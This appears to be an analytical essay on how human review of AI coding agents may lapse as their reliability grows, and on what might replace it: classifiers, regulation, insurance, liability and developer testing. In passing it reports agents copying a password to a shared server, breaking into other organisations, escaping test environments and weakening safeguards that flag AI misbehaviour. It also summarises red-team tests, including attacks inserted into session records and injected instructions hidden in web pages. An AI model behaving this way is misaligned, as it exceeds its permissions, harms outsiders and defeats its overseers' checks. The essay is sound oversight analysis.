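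METR's data give a slow and a fast doubling time. METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days on the long-run trend since GPT-2. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for a current doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. The projection below starts in May 2026, when METR's established suite reached its 16-hour limit.

| Customers stop reviewing 8-hour jobs at | Horizon needed | Fast case | Slow case |
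|---|---|---|---|
| 90% reliability | 100 hours | February 2027 | October 2027 |
| 99% reliability | 1,600 hours | May 2028 | December 2029 |

Faisal also reports that the best models in METR's November update can finish tasks that take people about a work week. Using this later starting point, 40 hours in November 2026, moves each date by about two months at most. But the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, so this is a weak check on the dates.

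Shorter jobs reach the threshold sooner. On the same assumptions, agents passed 90 percent on two-hour jobs such as the billing fix between July and September 2026. A customer with the $1,000 defect should therefore already have stopped paying for that review.

The doubling time is the most robust part of the projection. ErnestScribbler found that it changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, and a change of that size would shift the latest date by about four months. METR also expects horizons at higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend, because the 50 and 80 percent trends have been so alike.

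The slope matters much more. METR found that reasonable alternative curves lower recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raise their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. Together, these changes imply a steeper curve. If the slope were 1 instead of 0.6, agents would reach 99 percent reliability on eight-hour jobs between June 2027 and April 2028, up to 20 months earlier than in the table.

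### The same projection for real work

These dates apply to tidy benchmark tasks, and agents do worse on real ones. Naam calculated that OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon was about 12 minutes in September 2026. Reaching 90 percent on eight-hour jobs from there takes another 6.7 doublings, which puts the date between September 2028 and spring 2030. Naam also found that the internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark extrapolations predict, so even 2030 could be too early.

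OpenAI's completion rates suggest faster progress. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 35 percent of research tasks lasting four to eight hours without human help in October, up from 13 percent in March. The odds of success rose from about 0.15 to 0.54 in those seven months. If the odds keep growing at that rate, agents will complete 90 percent of these tasks in early 2028 and 99 percent about a year later.

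OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they give agents, so the rise may not be due only to improved ability. Finishing without help also doesn't mean the work would pass a strict review. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months still needed at least one human intervention.

Progress could also speed up. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI itself probably caused much of the acceleration, though it found no decisive evidence. If growth in time horizons sped up by the same factor, even the fast case could be too slow.

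The plausible dates for the 90 percent customer therefore run from early 2027 to 2030 or later. They also differ between kinds of work at the same company. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on an estimated 79 percent of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of jobs writing the code that serves models to users. Review would lapse one kind of job at a time, so a company might not notice any particular point at which it gave up human oversight.

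### Short jobs lose their reviewers

With a 1,600-hour horizon, an agent would get the billing fix right 99.7 percent of the time. A $60 review would then prevent less than $2 of expected losses, so hardly anyone would buy it.

The agent might still copy the password, because getting better at fixing code wouldn't give it access to the billing database.

When a customer stops reviewing pull requests, it loses a check that catches problems such as a faked test, a well-known security flaw or a secret key in the code. It also loses the person who might have asked where a test's realistic invoices came from. Ending review makes no difference to the copied password, because a reviewer of the pull request would have missed it anyway.

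### Long jobs outgrow their reviewers

The same agent would still fail often on jobs of several hundred hours, and customers would have good reason to review those. But the deliverables would be much larger, so people would need much longer to read them.

Suppose a ten-hour job produces 400 lines of code, which a reviewer can read in an hour. If the code grows in proportion, a 1,000-hour job produces 40,000 lines and takes 100 hours to read. Under the break-even model, a full review could still be worth paying for, because the cost of a defect may grow as much as the cost of review. But few companies will want to wait two and a half weeks for one person to finish reading. If the reviewer gets one eight-hour day and catches 60 percent of the defects in the lines they read, they catch about 5 percent of the defects in the whole job.

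The action record grows too. If a two-hour fix takes 300 actions, a reviewer who spends five seconds on each can read the record in 25 minutes. At the same rates, a 200-hour job takes 30,000 actions and about 42 hours to review. If one action in 10,000 is unauthorized, the chance of at least one unauthorized action is 3 percent in the shorter job and 95 percent in the longer one. The longer job is therefore more worth checking for misbehavior, but harder for a person to check.

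Customers will look for shortcuts, such as reading a sample, asking an agent for a summary, or checking a number that shows whether the job succeeded. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes the use of such a number at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. Nuro's agents work overnight to improve scores on the company's own evaluations, and they use those scores to track their progress. A score is a quick and sensible commercial check, but it contains even less information about the agent's conduct than a diff does. A summary contains more, but the reviewer then depends on the agent's honesty.

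People miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare, so customers stop reviewing sooner. Suppose reviewers catch 60 percent of defects when they are common but only 40 percent once they are rare. The customer with the $10,000 defect then stops reviewing at 98.5 percent reliability instead of 99 percent. For eight-hour jobs, that happens at a horizon of about 1,000 hours instead of 1,600, roughly two and a half to four and a half months earlier. The change is modest, but it means review stops paying for itself partly because reviewers have become worse at it.

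### Claude Code's new default

Automated checks are already replacing one form of human review. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode, which uses a classifier instead of permission prompts, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through cloud providers still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change their default too. In October, it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the same three plans.

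Claude Code still goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Users can also choose another mode, and those who had already set a default keep it.

Anthropic gave two main reasons. It argued that users had come to approve prompts out of habit, and that the classifier stops more dangerous commands than users do. It also wanted agents to work longer without interruption. Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode produce about 25 percent more pull requests, although keen adopters may have been more productive anyway. If their companies spend no more time on review than before, each pull request gets a fifth less review time.

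The change shows how readily a company will drop human checks that take a lot of time and catch little, and it leaves the pull request as the main thing a person sees. It differs from the lapse that the projection describes, because Anthropic didn't argue that Claude had become too reliable to check, and customers still review finished work.

Some customers already work this way. At Adobe, agents build and verify pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers receive finished pull requests. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as under the previous default. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, usually runs three or four sessions at once. One agent Zhou started at 10 p.m. worked until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests to read in the morning.

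Some companies now have people review the agent's work but no longer have them supervise its actions. These examples come from customers Anthropic chose to promote the product, so they don't show how common this is.

### Why customers might keep paying

The review band will move up to longer jobs, which customers will probably buy. A company that can hire an agent for a 500-hour project has a new reason to pay for review, so total spending on review might grow.

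Companies will still order short jobs once agents can do long ones, and they will probably order more of them because short jobs will get cheaper. Each job is another chance for an agent to run into a missing password or a broken server, and no reviewer will be checking the result. The review industry could therefore grow while covering a smaller share of what agents do.

Review should last longer in trades where defects are very expensive. If a defect costs $1 million, the same $60 review is worth buying until the agent is 99.99 percent reliable. Reaching that reliability on eight-hour jobs would take more than 14 further doublings, which wouldn't happen before 2030 even in the fast case. A curve fitted to a few hundred tasks can't be trusted that far out, but the customer clearly has reason to keep checking for years.

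Vorwerck gives the example of Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll and benefits company Gusto. Kunsman switches out of auto mode when Claude works on production infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. The break-even model predicts this behavior, because he weighs the time saved against how bad a mistake could be. His checking is also useful safety oversight, since it covers actions and not only results.

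Some users also keep checks that mainly protect other people. Zhou reads every comment Claude writes on a colleague's pull request before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, a manager at the healthcare technology company Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Both could have a reason for these checks without thinking about AI safety, because an embarrassing message reflects on the sender. The checks still support the case for overlap better than the break-even model does, because that model counts only the customer's money.

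Customers can also buy controls that don't depend on a reviewer. Gusto routes its agents' connections to outside tools through a layer that limits permissions and inspects prompts. Magnussen said it would be very dangerous to let employees build their own agent workflows without telemetry (an automatic record of activity). Garner Health has 550 employees using agents, so its own operations are at risk. Companies like these may keep paying for some safety oversight after they stop reading the code.

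### Whether automated checks are an improvement

The best argument against worrying about losing human review is that it provided little protection. Anthropic's testers stopped 14 percent of dangerous commands and its classifier stopped 89 percent, so a customer who replaces permission prompts with the classifier is probably safer, at least from obvious dangers.

Outside tests give some more support. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the systems it protects. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the original had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the original had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

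In a second test, Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, tried to hijack agents with malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other material. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09 percent of the time on average. The result is therefore mostly due to the models themselves, and it provides little evidence of how well the classifier would stop a model that overreached on its own initiative.

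The copied billing password is a fairer test of the classifier. Anthropic has given it explicit rules about where an agent may use and share secrets, so it might well have blocked the copy. But the shared server belonged to the same company, so both the classifier and a human reviewer would have needed information showing that other teams could log in to it.

Automated checks therefore weaken the case for having people review every action before the agent takes it. But someone still has to pay to maintain the checks, test them for gaps and read what they flag. The agent's developer can do all of this, but so could others who care for different reasons.

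### Regulators

A regulator can require oversight that no customer would buy. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

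This addresses several weaknesses of commercial review. The logs could show how an agent behaved, and the overseer would have to look beyond the deliverable. The aim is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so harm to outsiders counts. Large fines for violations give a company a financial reason to comply even when its agents are very reliable.

The main gap is coverage. The Act's high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and safety components of critical infrastructure, along with AI in certain regulated products. An agent that screens job applicants is covered, but one that fixes a subscription service's billing code normally isn't. Article 14 also doesn't set a minimum catch rate, so a company could appoint a trained overseer with a stop button and still miss most dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did.

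The rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to postpone the rules to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On the benchmark projection, the 90 percent customer would stop reviewing eight-hour jobs before the earlier of these new dates.

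Rules for the companies that develop the most capable models are further along. Since August 2025, the EU has required these companies to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, and the Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later. California's SB 53 has similar aims. These laws make developers pay for some oversight of the worst risks, but they don't fund checks for things like a copied password in a customer's project.

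### Insurers

An insurer that covers agents' mistakes has a reason to find anything that could lead to a claim. It can also see patterns that one customer can't. A company that suffers one leak in 1,000 jobs may see none for months, while an insurer with hundreds of such clients will see leaks regularly. The insurer could then charge less to clients who keep action records, restrict their agents' access or let an auditor inspect a sample.

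Insurance is a plausible way to fund safety oversight after ordinary review has ended, because an insurer cares about losses, not about whether each job was done well. But it will pay only to prevent losses it might have to cover. An intrusion that nobody discovers never produces a claim. Policies also cap payouts, so an insurer has little reason to prevent losses above the cap. And if many clients use the same model, one fault could cause claims from all of them at once, a kind of risk insurers try to avoid.

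The market for AI liability insurance is small. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A company with such an exclusion may have no cover under its general liability policy when an agent harms someone. Meanwhile, specialists have begun to sell separate cover. Armilla offers policies backed by Lloyd's underwriters, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance with a standard that it has agents audited against. An exclusion could still improve oversight, since a company that must bear its own losses has more reason to prevent them, but it doesn't help victims if the company can't pay.

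### Courts

Liability can make customers bear losses that would otherwise fall on outsiders. In the earlier example of leaked secrets, a customer who had to pay for every leak would keep buying review until its agent was 95 percent reliable, rather than stopping at 90 percent. If victims traced and won compensation for only one leak in ten, the customer would stop at 90.5 percent.

So liability does little about the harms that are hardest to detect, such as Claude's break-ins at organizations that hadn't noticed them. It could even discourage companies from keeping complete action records, because they might prove a victim's case.

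The EU's new Product Liability Directive partly deals with that problem. It treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. But the directive compensates only individuals, for injury, property damage and loss of private data, so it doesn't cover a business whose production database an agent has wiped. In 2025 the Commission also withdrew a separate AI liability proposal that would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove.

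Governments can sue without waiting for a victim to sue first. EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments. The state wants a court order requiring safeguards. If the state wins, OpenAI would have to pay for oversight of conduct that no customer's review would have revealed. But the case concerns one company's tests and doesn't establish who is responsible when a customer's agent harms an outsider during ordinary work.

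### Developers

Developers already pay for some safety oversight. Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code subscribers for the extra computing that the classifier uses, and it paid for the tests by Apollo, Trajectory Labs and the 1,053 testers. A developer can spread such costs over all its customers. It can also check every action before it runs, including actions in two-hour jobs that nobody reviews.

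A developer will spend money to detect failures that could damage its business. A deleted production database or a break-in at another company brings bad publicity. Blocking too much also hurts the developer, because the customer notices every interruption and may switch to a rival. But a missed leak may hurt only a stranger who never learns which agent caused it. A developer that considered only its own profits would therefore tend to set the classifier too leniently for harms to outsiders.

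Anthropic has resisted that incentive in at least one respect. It designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. Customers can still switch this protection off by leaving auto mode, or they can run the command themselves.

The safeguards themselves also need to be checked. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. A customer can't easily tell whether something similar has happened to the classifier that monitors the agents it uses. Outside testers can look for such failures, but at present the developer usually chooses and pays the testers and decides what to publish.

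The effort developers put into safety can also depend on what has recently gone wrong. EconoTimes reports that the time OpenAI's researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area the company tracks. OpenAI attributed the rise to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in.
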